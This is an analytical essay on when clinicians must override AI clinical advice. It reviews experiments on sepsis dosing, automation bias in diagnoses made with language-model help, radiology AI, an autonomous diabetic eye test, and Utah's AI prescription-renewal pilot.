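Negotiation resolves the dilemma only if it leads to better decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical-care physicians and a different sepsis model. The model had outperformed doctors on past records overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, so the study used complex cases. Five experts rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, and those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time. If they had always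 followed the recommendation, they would have done so 31.8% of the time.

The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the advice helped. But it does show that physicians can do much better than the advice they receive, often by choosing a treatment one step away from a poor recommendation. Seeing a recommendation still made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and this effect was not clearly smaller for poor recommendations. Physicians' judgment therefore protects against some of the system's mistakes but not all of them.

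### When the dose is plainly unsafe

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor chose doses and then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written themselves. Four of the recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

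The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. The figure rises to 92% when it includes cases where they did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, and the study's abstract gives only this higher figure. Since the duty to intervene includes questioning a decision, 92% is a fair estimate of how often the doctors met it, assuming that the senior doctor would have rejected the dose. Nobody stopped or queried about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe doses, so a strict duty to intervene would deprive some patients of good treatment.

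Doctors would probably stop fewer unsafe doses on a real ward. Those in the study were under no time pressure, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses may have inflated the share they stopped. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse argued for letting the machine's dose go ahead, and two junior doctors who had decided to stop it changed their minds.

The doctors probably recognised unsafe advice mainly from the recommended dose, which they could do without understanding the software, rather than from the explanations beside it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 of them. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe but did not look significantly more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.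 In an earlier experiment with 86 doctors, Nagendran and colleagues had found that a recommended dose shifted prescriptions by about the same amount with or without an explanation.

Deciding which doses are plainly unsafe is harder than it sounds. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four decisions that the researchers considered obviously dangerous, based on expert opinion and published studies. It also reports how often doctors had made these decisions in past records when the patient's readings were in the relevant range. In the table, pressure means mean arterial pressure, and venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has.

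| Dangerous decision | Patient's readings | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Pressure below 55 | 53.7% |
| More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kg per minute | Pressure above 95 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Pressure 55 or lower, venous pressure 5 or lower | 53.8% |
| More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | Pressure 75 or higher, venous pressure 15 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 37.4% |

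Doctors rarely gave a very high vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure was already high, but they left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The AI Clinician would have made the four decisions slightly less often than the doctors did, and less often still after the researchers retrained it with a penalty for each one.

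### The conditions for a duty to intervene

None of these studies sets out when a doctor must intervene. Together, though, they suggest that she has this duty if she has the time and means to act and at least one of the following is true:

- She has relevant information that the machine lacks.
- The output is one that no competent clinician would accept.
- The system is outside its intended use.
- She knows, or should know, of a fault or warning that affects the output.

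Each item on the list gives her a reason to doubt the output even though she can't see inside the software, so she meets the epistemic condition. She also meets the control condition because she has the time and means to intervene.

In a hypothetical case, a 70-kilogram man has sepsis from pneumonia. At eight in the morning his mean arterial pressure is 62, and a pump is giving him the vasopressor noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A system like the AI Clinician recommends increasing the noradrenaline to 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute and giving 100 millilitres of fluid an hour until noon. Nothing in the chart or at the bedside suggests that the recommendation is wrong, and the doctor agrees with it. If the dose harms him because of a hidden flaw in the training data, she had no duty to intervene and is not to blame.

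#### Information the machine lacks

Suppose the system recommends 250 millilitres of fluid an hour, which comes to a litre by noon. The doctor finds that the patient's legs are swollen and his lungs sound wet, and an ultrasound suggests that more fluid will not help. She should refuse the fluid but can still accept the 0.15 micrograms of noradrenaline, as the clinicians who negotiated might have done.

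The duty can also arise after she has accepted a recommendation. If his pressure reaches 98 by nine o'clock on the higher noradrenaline dose, she should reduce the dose then, because the system will not reassess him until noon.

How hard she must look for such information is open to dispute. Examining the patient is ordinary care, so not having seen his legs would not excuse her. Requiring an ultrasound scan before each of the day's six recommendations would demand much more of her, and it would bring back the dilemma Habli and colleagues describe, since she would be doing all the work herself.

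#### An output no competent clinician would accept

This time the patient's pressure is already high, at 100, and the system recommends 0.70 micrograms of noradrenaline, seven times his current dose. That is above the 0.65 limit in the table. The doctor must stop it even if she doesn't know what went wrong.

This condition is the most contested because such a system is meant to find treatments that doctors would not have chosen. Festor and colleagues call the problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which advice that is better on average may occasionally be harmful and the doctor has no context for telling when. In their reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues reported that more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, at most 5% had. If a treatment's rarity alone created a duty to override, doctors would have to reject the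 system's advice in almost a third of its states.

The condition should therefore depend on foreseeable harm, and it works best for gross overdoses. If the system recommended 0.30 micrograms at a pressure of 62, the doctor might reasonably question the dose or ask a colleague, but it is unclear whether she would have to override it. Recommendations to do nothing are also difficult to judge. If the patient's pressure fell to 52 and the system recommended no vasopressor and no fluid, the researchers would call this obviously dangerous, yet many doctors have made the same decision.

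#### Use outside the intended use

Suppose instead that the patient does not have sepsis. He is recovering from a planned hip operation, his blood pressure is 62 because of the anaesthetic, and he is taking antibiotics only to prevent an infection. The system treats him as a sepsis patient and recommends 0.15 micrograms of noradrenaline and 250 millilitres of fluid an hour. The doctor should treat him as she would without this advice. The dose might suit him, but the system calculated it from patients with a different problem.

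The AI Clinician is a research system, so the entry rules for its hospital trial are the closest thing it has to a stated intended use. According to the trial details on Syfrah, the researchers excluded planned surgical patients and patients whose care plan rules out vasopressors.

A system's intended use also limits the questions it can answer. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* points out that the AI Clinician never evaluated steroids. If the doctor is considering 200 milligrams of hydrocortisone a day for the patient with pneumonia, the lack of a recommendation from the system is not evidence for or against it.

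It is less clear who must notice the misuse. If the hospital switched the system on for every bed, the hospital made the first mistake. The doctor shares the responsibility only if she knew, or could easily have found out, which patients the system was for.

#### A known fault or warning

The patient with pneumonia is now receiving 0.20 micrograms of noradrenaline. That morning the hospital warned staff that some pumps had stopped sending data to the record. The system reads his current dose as zero and recommends 0.05 micrograms. This would cut his dose by three-quarters and his blood pressure could collapse, though on the screen it looks like a cautious start. A doctor who has received the warning must check the pump and reject the recommendation. Missing pump data is a realistic problem. Komorowski and colleagues could not use many hospitals' records because the records lacked real-time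 pump rates.

A vague warning is a weaker basis for a duty to intervene than a specific one. A notice that the system is less reliable in complex cases, as the 2026 experiment found for its model, is a reason for the doctor to take more care with a very sick patient, but she cannot tell from it which dose is wrong. A general statement that the system can make mistakes is even less informative and should not shift responsibility to her.

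#### Time and means to act

Finally, suppose the system, unlike the AI Clinician, controls the pump directly. It is about to raise the noradrenaline to 0.70 micrograms while the patient's pressure is 100, and it gives the doctor 30 seconds to object. She is resuscitating someone in the next room and cannot reach the controls. The dose is plainly unsafe, but she has no duty to stop it because she cannot. If the pump had to wait for her approval, she would have time to refuse, and approving the dose would be a serious failure.

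The means to intervene include authority and help as well as a stop button. In the simulation, junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior doctors 28% of the time. A junior doctor who doubts a dose can often meet her duty by calling a senior colleague, but not if the hospital has left her without one at night.

Nobody has established how much time is enough. The doctors who stopped 83% of the unsafe doses could take as long as they liked, so that figure does not show how many they would stop in 30 seconds. British law on self-driving cars addresses a similar question for drivers, but hospitals have no equivalent rule on how long a doctor needs to assess a dose while looking after other patients.

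## Experiments in which physicians were given wrong AI advice

The doctors in the sepsis simulation stopped most of the unsafe doses, but the researchers had made those doses extreme. Most wrong advice is harder to recognise, and sometimes a doctor's only clue is how her patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors, to test whether doctors could learn from patients' outcomes that an AI system was wrong.

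Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease, using an unproven drug. According to the instructions, an AI system had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor read the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. The doctors then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

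| | First experiment: drug works | Second experiment: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

These effects are large, with an average gap between the two labels of about 0.9 standard deviations for treatment and 0.7 for the ratings in both experiments.

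The doctors' own choices help explain why seeing the outcomes did not correct their mistake. In the first experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and about 17 of the "less sensitive" patients. She would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and about 14 in the second, so if she simply counted recoveries, she would have concluded that the labels were right. To discover the error, she had to compare recovery rates among only the patients she had treated, which were 70% in both groups.

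The task was very artificial. The doctors had no medical history to consult and no patient to examine, and Vinas and colleagues took participants' word that they were doctors. The doctors were not told whether anyone had validated the AI system, so it may have been sensible to trust it at first. Because no group worked without labels, the second experiment cannot show how much of the doctors' faith in a useless drug came from the AI. People often overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway. In the first experiment, doctors who thought the system more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely, which suggests that scepticism offers little protection.

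Premise 3 of the argument for relief is that nothing available to the doctor would have revealed the error. Strictly speaking, that was false here, because the doctors saw all the outcomes they needed. But the epistemic condition concerns what someone could reasonably have known. A doctor in a real clinic sees her results over months, her patients differ in many other ways, and some never come back. It would be harsh to expect her to find an error there that most doctors missed when the results appeared at once.

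### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

An error about a single patient might be easier to catch, because the doctor can compare the advice with the patient's symptoms. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 that tested how physicians responded to such errors. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model that generates text in reply to questions. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

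Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The flawed advice contained planted errors in only three of the six cases, so these averages understate the effect of an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Physicians didn't have to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it. The effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger.

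*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians before and after they saw a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. The physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the model's advice was wrong.

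### Whether explanations, training or experience help

According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), a study published in *JAMA* that year found that physicians made less accurate diagnoses when they used a biased AI tool. Explaining to them how the tool had formed its predictions did not solve the problem.

Language models can give much fuller explanations in ordinary prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with short descriptions and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left in GPT-4's own errors and added none. Radiologists who saw the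 reasoning were more accurate than those without AI, by 12.2 percentage points, and than those who saw the bare diagnosis, by 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with this reasoning and 25% to 31% of those that came with almost none. They followed 91% to 94% of the right diagnoses with reasoning and 81% to 90% without. Compared with a bare answer, the reasoning seems to have made radiologists more likely to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it produced the reasoning. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three versions of the advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

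*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same pattern. Explanations led participants to follow more of the correct AI advice (74.6%, up from 69.9%). Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Citations can make physicians less likely to reject wrong AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians adopted 77% of the model's correct advice when it had a supporting citation and 34% when it had none. But they resisted 35% of the wrong advice with a citation, compared with 92% without one. They seem to have treated the citation as a sign of quality even when the advice was wrong. A model's explanation of its own advice is weak evidence that the advice is correct, because a language model can produce plausible reasons for wrong answers as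 well as right ones.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which physicians resisted misleading AI explanations better than laypeople did, but deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Having doctors commit to an answer first could reduce this deference, but it may also make good advice less helpful to them. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when they came early and made little difference once the doctor had a hypothesis.

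Training did not prevent the harm in the Pakistani trial. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of their output. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more success with cues shown at the moment of decision. Seventy-two trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light signal and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

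The traffic light, unlike an explanation, comes from outside the system that made the error. It gives the physician a reason to doubt a particular recommendation, as a specific warning about a faulty pump would. It would not help with an error that all the models share, and a misleading green light could make matters worse.

The wording of a general warning can also affect how many errors people make. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, participants initially made errors 13% of the time if they had read that the AI was "20% wrong", 20% if they had read that it was "80% correct", and 29% if they had no information. The two descriptions mean the same thing, but the first directs attention to the errors. Classifying cells is much simpler than diagnosing a patient, so the effect on doctors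 could be smaller.

Experience helps more clearly, but not enough to make a doctor a reliable check on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was the verdict of a new AI product. The first 10 verdicts were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the verdict was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. It is hard to call a doctor careless for an error that four out of five comparable colleagues would have made after seeing the same wrong verdict.

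### Errors that physicians did catch

Some results count strongly against the premise that clinicians often cannot correct the machine. The most striking come from actual practice. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans with radiologists who had access to the AI results. The AI services raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 bleeds, while the radiologists raised 4 and missed 12. The radiologists must therefore have rejected at least 289 of the false alarms and found at least 33 of the missed bleeds. The study was not a randomised trial and does not show what the radiologists would have concluded without AI, but it does show that the AI's errors rarely misled them.

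Radiologists also did well in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which tested a tool on children with a brittle-bone disease. At least five radiologists disagreed with the tool on 86 occasions, and they were right 76 times. Most of the tool's errors were missed fractures. This is better evidence for the value of a group than of a single doctor, because it excludes the occasions when only one or two radiologists noticed a problem.

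In these two studies, the radiologists could look at the same image the machine analyzed and reach their own conclusion without needing to understand the software. The doctors in the drug sensitivity experiments could not directly observe the property the AI was supposed to measure. They could only infer it from a series of outcomes.

Clinicians who have the image can still miss a machine's error, as the radiologists misled by the false mammogram verdicts did. It also matters how recognisable the error is. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when an AI system raised false alarms on mammograms, the second radiologist corrected 63% of those over large, harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those over tiny harmless deposits, and only 21% of those over harmless lumps. Large deposits often look recognisably benign, whereas a harmless lump can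 look much like a cancer. A clinician's ability to correct a machine therefore varies with the type of error, even within one task and one system.

### When checking pays

A clinician who catches some of a machine's errors can still make the overall results worse, because she will also reject some correct outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine errs in 5 of 100 cases, and that the clinician catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 10% of its correct outputs. She fixes at most 2 of the 5 errors and introduces errors in 9.5 of the 95 cases it got right, so the number of patients who receive a wrong decision rises from 5 to at least 12.5.

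In general, let *e* be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the clinician replaces with the right decision, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she replaces with a wrong one. The change in the share of right decisions is then

*ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*

Checking improves accuracy when this is positive, which happens when

*e* > *w* / (*w* + *c*)

With the numbers above, checking would help only if the machine's error rate exceeded 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 20%. If the clinician wrongly overrode just 1% of correct outputs, this threshold would fall to 2.4%. Checking a machine with a 5% error rate would then fix up to 2 cases in every 100 and introduce about 1 new error.

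The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but some do more harm than others. In the first example, checking is still worthwhile if an uncaught machine error does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a wrong override (9.5 divided by 2). Drug errors could easily differ by that much, since a gross overdose can kill, while a doctor who refuses a suitable dose can often give it an hour later. The calculation should also include the clinician's time, which she could have spent on other patients.

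The next table puts real figures beside the illustrative ones. All of the numbers are per 100 cases.

| Example | Machine errors | Errors fixed by checking | Correct outputs disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 10% wrong overrides | 5 | At most 2 | 9.5 |
| Illustration, 1% wrong overrides | 5 | At most 2 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 20 | At most 13.9 | 4.8 to 7.4 |
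| Brain scans in practice | 9.9 | At least 9.4 | At most 0.5 |

The row for GPT-4 shows why "at most" matters. The radiologists overrode 13.9 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases, but no more than about half of those overrides can have ended in the right diagnosis, because Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. A doctor can recognise that advice is wrong without knowing what is right. The same difficulty arises in complex sepsis cases, where Sivaraman and colleagues found that unaided physicians chose a top-rated treatment less than half the time.

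The radiologists did better with the model's reasoning than without any AI, but worse than the model would have done alone. A trial in which AI makes doctors more accurate therefore does not prove that their checking improves on the AI's own answers.

Checking the AI's advice helped a great deal on the brain scans, where the radiologists interpreted the images themselves. This is also the most laborious way to check, because it repeats much of the work the AI was supposed to save, as Habli, Sujan and Lawton point out in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (2024).

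The case for checking every output weakens as machines improve. At a 1% error rate, a clinician who catches 40% of errors must wrongly override fewer than about 1 in 250 correct outputs to improve accuracy. She still has a duty to intervene when she has a specific reason for doubt, because the machine is much more likely to be wrong in those cases, even if its overall error rate is low. A general instruction to be sceptical does not identify such cases and may mainly increase wrong overrides.

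### Giving the clinician something to assess

Makers could also change what appears on the screen. The liability-sink article suggested that the diabetes software show the likely blood results under each treatment, which the doctor could combine with what she knows about the patient. If he often forgets meals, she could see how much benefit he would give up by avoiding insulin and decide whether it is worth the danger. A recommendation alone would reflect a trade-off between benefit and danger that didn't account for the missed meals.

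In their white paper, Lawton and colleagues compared several outputs in the mock consultations about insulin and caesarean sections. They call the project Shared CAIRE, short for Shared Care AI Role Evaluation. Each clinician tried three of six arrangements:

1. No AI.
2. A recommendation alone.
3. Relevant information, such as the risk that the womb will rupture during birth, but no recommendation.
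4. The same kind of information with a recommendation.
5. A chatbot that agrees a decision with the patient, which the clinician can approve or replace with an ordinary consultation.
6. A chatbot that talks to the patient first and passes the conversation and its recommendation to the clinician, who then sees the patient.

The clinicians generally preferred the third arrangement. They found the figures useful because they did not have to remember or look them up and could show them to the patient. Several disliked recommendations that gave a simple answer to a complicated question. The chatbot transcripts took too long to read. In the fifth arrangement, every clinician chose to see the patient instead of approving the chatbot's decision, so the software saved no consultations.

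In one scenario, the tool recommended a vaginal birth for a woman whose record showed a vertical scar from an earlier operation and a previous baby born at 26 weeks. One clinician said it is well established that such a history rules out a vaginal birth, but she also said of the tool, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." She expected an expert panel to conclude that the output had distracted her from the right decision and that she was at fault. Without the recommendation, she would have had the same facts about the patient and no contrary advice.

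Besides automation bias, Lawton and colleagues describe a problem they call algorithmic deference, in which a clinician may follow advice she believes is second-best, particularly to protect herself from liability. Better explanations would not solve this, because her reason for following the advice is legal rather than medical. The white paper therefore recommends that AI tools give clinicians information without recommendations until product liability law changes.

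The project shows what clinicians prefer, not which output helps them catch the most errors. With 21 clinicians and six arrangements, it was almost certainly too small to measure that. The other experiments also give reasons for caution. In the study by Vinas and colleagues, doctors followed the labels even though these were predictions of how patients would respond to a drug, not instructions to give it. Offering several answers doesn't guarantee more independent thought either. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's five likeliest diagnoses accepted its first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong, far more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering anything else.

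Hospital policy can also turn information back into a recommendation. If a policy requires insulin above a certain risk score, the score determines the treatment even though the software provides no recommendation. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals against connecting tools to protocols in this way.

Predicted outcomes therefore remedy only part of the data asymmetry. They help when the doctor has information that the machine lacks, such as the missed meals, because she can see where it fits. But a hidden flaw in the training data would make the predicted blood results wrong in a way she could not see.

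Habli and colleagues propose starting from the part of the task that people find difficult. Ambulance call handlers miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Developers have responded with AI that listens to the call and identifies the arrest, but this has not demonstrably improved overall performance in practice. An alternative is software that makes slurred speech or a bad phone line easier to understand. The call handler can hear whether the result makes sense, and still decides from what the caller says.

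They also suggest "decision referral", in which the machine decides the cases it can classify with high certainty and sends the rest to clinicians. Clinicians then spend their time where the machine is most likely to be wrong. The share of work saved may be smaller than the share of cases the machine decides, because it takes the easiest ones. Nobody rechecks those cases, so the approach requires strong evidence that the machine's certainty is justified.

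## An eye test and a prescription service that decide without a doctor

Some health services already divide cases between software and clinicians in this way. No clinician checks the cases that the software decides, so the main question is usually whether the maker is responsible for an error or nobody is.

The longest-established example is LumineticsCore (formerly called IDx-DR), a test for eye disease in people with diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

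### A retinal test in the family doctor's clinic

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, when patients often notice nothing wrong, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. With LumineticsCore, patients can have the examination at the clinic where they already go for their diabetes.

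*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A clinic staff member with about four hours of training takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One program checks within seconds whether the photographs are sharp and show the right area. If not, the staff member retakes them, and after repeated failures the system recommends drops to widen the pupils. A second program has separate detectors for the typical signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines their findings to determine whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy.

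According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the result goes directly into the patient's health record without a specialist looking at the photographs. A patient with a positive result should see an eye specialist. American guidelines recommend that a patient with no disease or only mild disease be examined again a year later.

The family doctor is poorly placed to check the result. She can look at the photographs, but few family doctors are trained to grade a retina, whereas the radiologists who corrected the AI's mistakes on brain scans could read the scans themselves. Even specialists struggle without good images. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that expert graders found. If the test misses early disease in a patient who has no symptoms, nothing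 else in the consultation is likely to reveal the error.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The clinics' own staff ran the test. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of each retina, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers could compare the two results for 819 patients.

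The test detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The researchers had discussed minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% with the FDA beforehand. In the raw counts, the test missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy and raised false alarms for 65 of the 621 others.

The researchers had recruited 319 of these patients by a method meant to bring in more cases of the disease. Of the other 500 patients, 97 had the disease. The second column of the table gives estimates for a clinic whose patients resembled those 500, based on the trial's sensitivity and specificity.

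| Per 1,000 patients with a result | Whole trial | Patients like the other 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 211 | 169 |
| Disease missed | 31 | 25 |
| False alarm | 79 | 75 |
| Correctly cleared | 679 | 731 |

About 30% of positive results are therefore false alarms, while 3% to 4% of negative results are wrong. False alarms do less harm than missed cases, because a specialist examines those patients before anyone treats them. A patient whose disease is missed goes home reassured and may not have another test for a year.

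Most of the missed cases were moderate. The test detected all 16 cases of the most advanced form of retinopathy. But when the researchers considered the retinal scans as well as the photographs, 51 patients had disease that threatened their sight, and the test missed four of them.

Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the test, so the trial was not independent of the maker. But the outside grading and the targets set in advance make the results more credible than most claims a company makes about its own product. A clinic can use the results to consider the test's error rate before buying the system, but not to tell which of its patients the test has missed.

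### What the maker takes on

*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous AI in healthcare as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator "assumes medical liability". Under this definition, a creator cannot call its system autonomous and leave the clinician liable for its decisions. This puts liability on the creator, who is best placed to find the system's faults.

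*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the maker's liability for IDx-DR as contractual and calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional". Such a contract binds the maker and the clinic, but the patient has not signed it and can still sue the clinic, which would then have to recover the money from the maker. The contract also doesn't prevent a medical board from disciplining the doctor.

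Abramoff and colleagues' definition covers the system's clinical decisions, so the clearest case for the maker to pay is a wrong result from usable photographs of an eligible patient. It does not obviously cover mistakes by the clinic, such as testing the wrong person or losing a referral. Some errors might involve both, as when the operator takes a bad photograph and the quality program fails to reject it. The definition does not settle who pays then, or whether the maker can cap the amount. A clinic should check its contract for both points before relying on the promise.

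### What the clinic still owes

The clinic must first choose eligible patients. The FDA authorised the test for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. A doctor who uses it to monitor known retinopathy is going outside its intended use, and can find the earlier diagnosis in the patient's notes.

The clinic must also obtain usable images or send the patient elsewhere. In the trial, 33 of 852 patients got no result because their photographs were too poor, and ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. A receptionist who files "insufficient image quality" as a negative result could leave such a patient untreated. The clinic would be at fault, because the system had reported that it could not produce a result.

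Patients with symptoms need a referral whatever the test result. Suppose a woman tests negative but tells her doctor that dark spots appeared in her vision last week. The doctor now has information that was not in the photographs, and so has a duty to intervene. The maker's promise should not excuse the doctor for sending her home.

She also should not tell patients that a negative result means healthy eyes, because the test looks for only one disease. In the trial, six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, tested negative for retinopathy. Thirteen of the 26 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss, also tested negative. The test was used correctly, but a patient who took the result as a general check might skip an examination she needed.

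### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, software from Doctronic, an American company with a health chatbot, has the broader task of deciding whether patients should continue taking their medicines. That decision depends on facts that a photograph can't show.

State and federal laws normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time to let a company test a product. The terms for one such company, Doctronic, are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. For 12 months, Doctronic's software may authorise pharmacists to renew Utah residents' existing prescriptions, and the state's licensing division will not take action against the company for unlicensed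 practice. The service started in January 2026.

A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests, and whether the drug is working. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It passes the request to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the drug may be causing a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer a renewal to a doctor.

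The original list of 192 drugs included common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives, but no controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Blood thinners were still on the list in July 2026, when *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported objections from Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board. A blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith said that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. The software asks about new illnesses, but the patient has to know about them and mention them.

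In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the service. The board had not known of the agreement beforehand. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

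### How much the first results show

The agreement has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the software sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first phase was due to end after 250 patients, but the state now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of drugs, as well as its own approval, before that group can move to the second phase.

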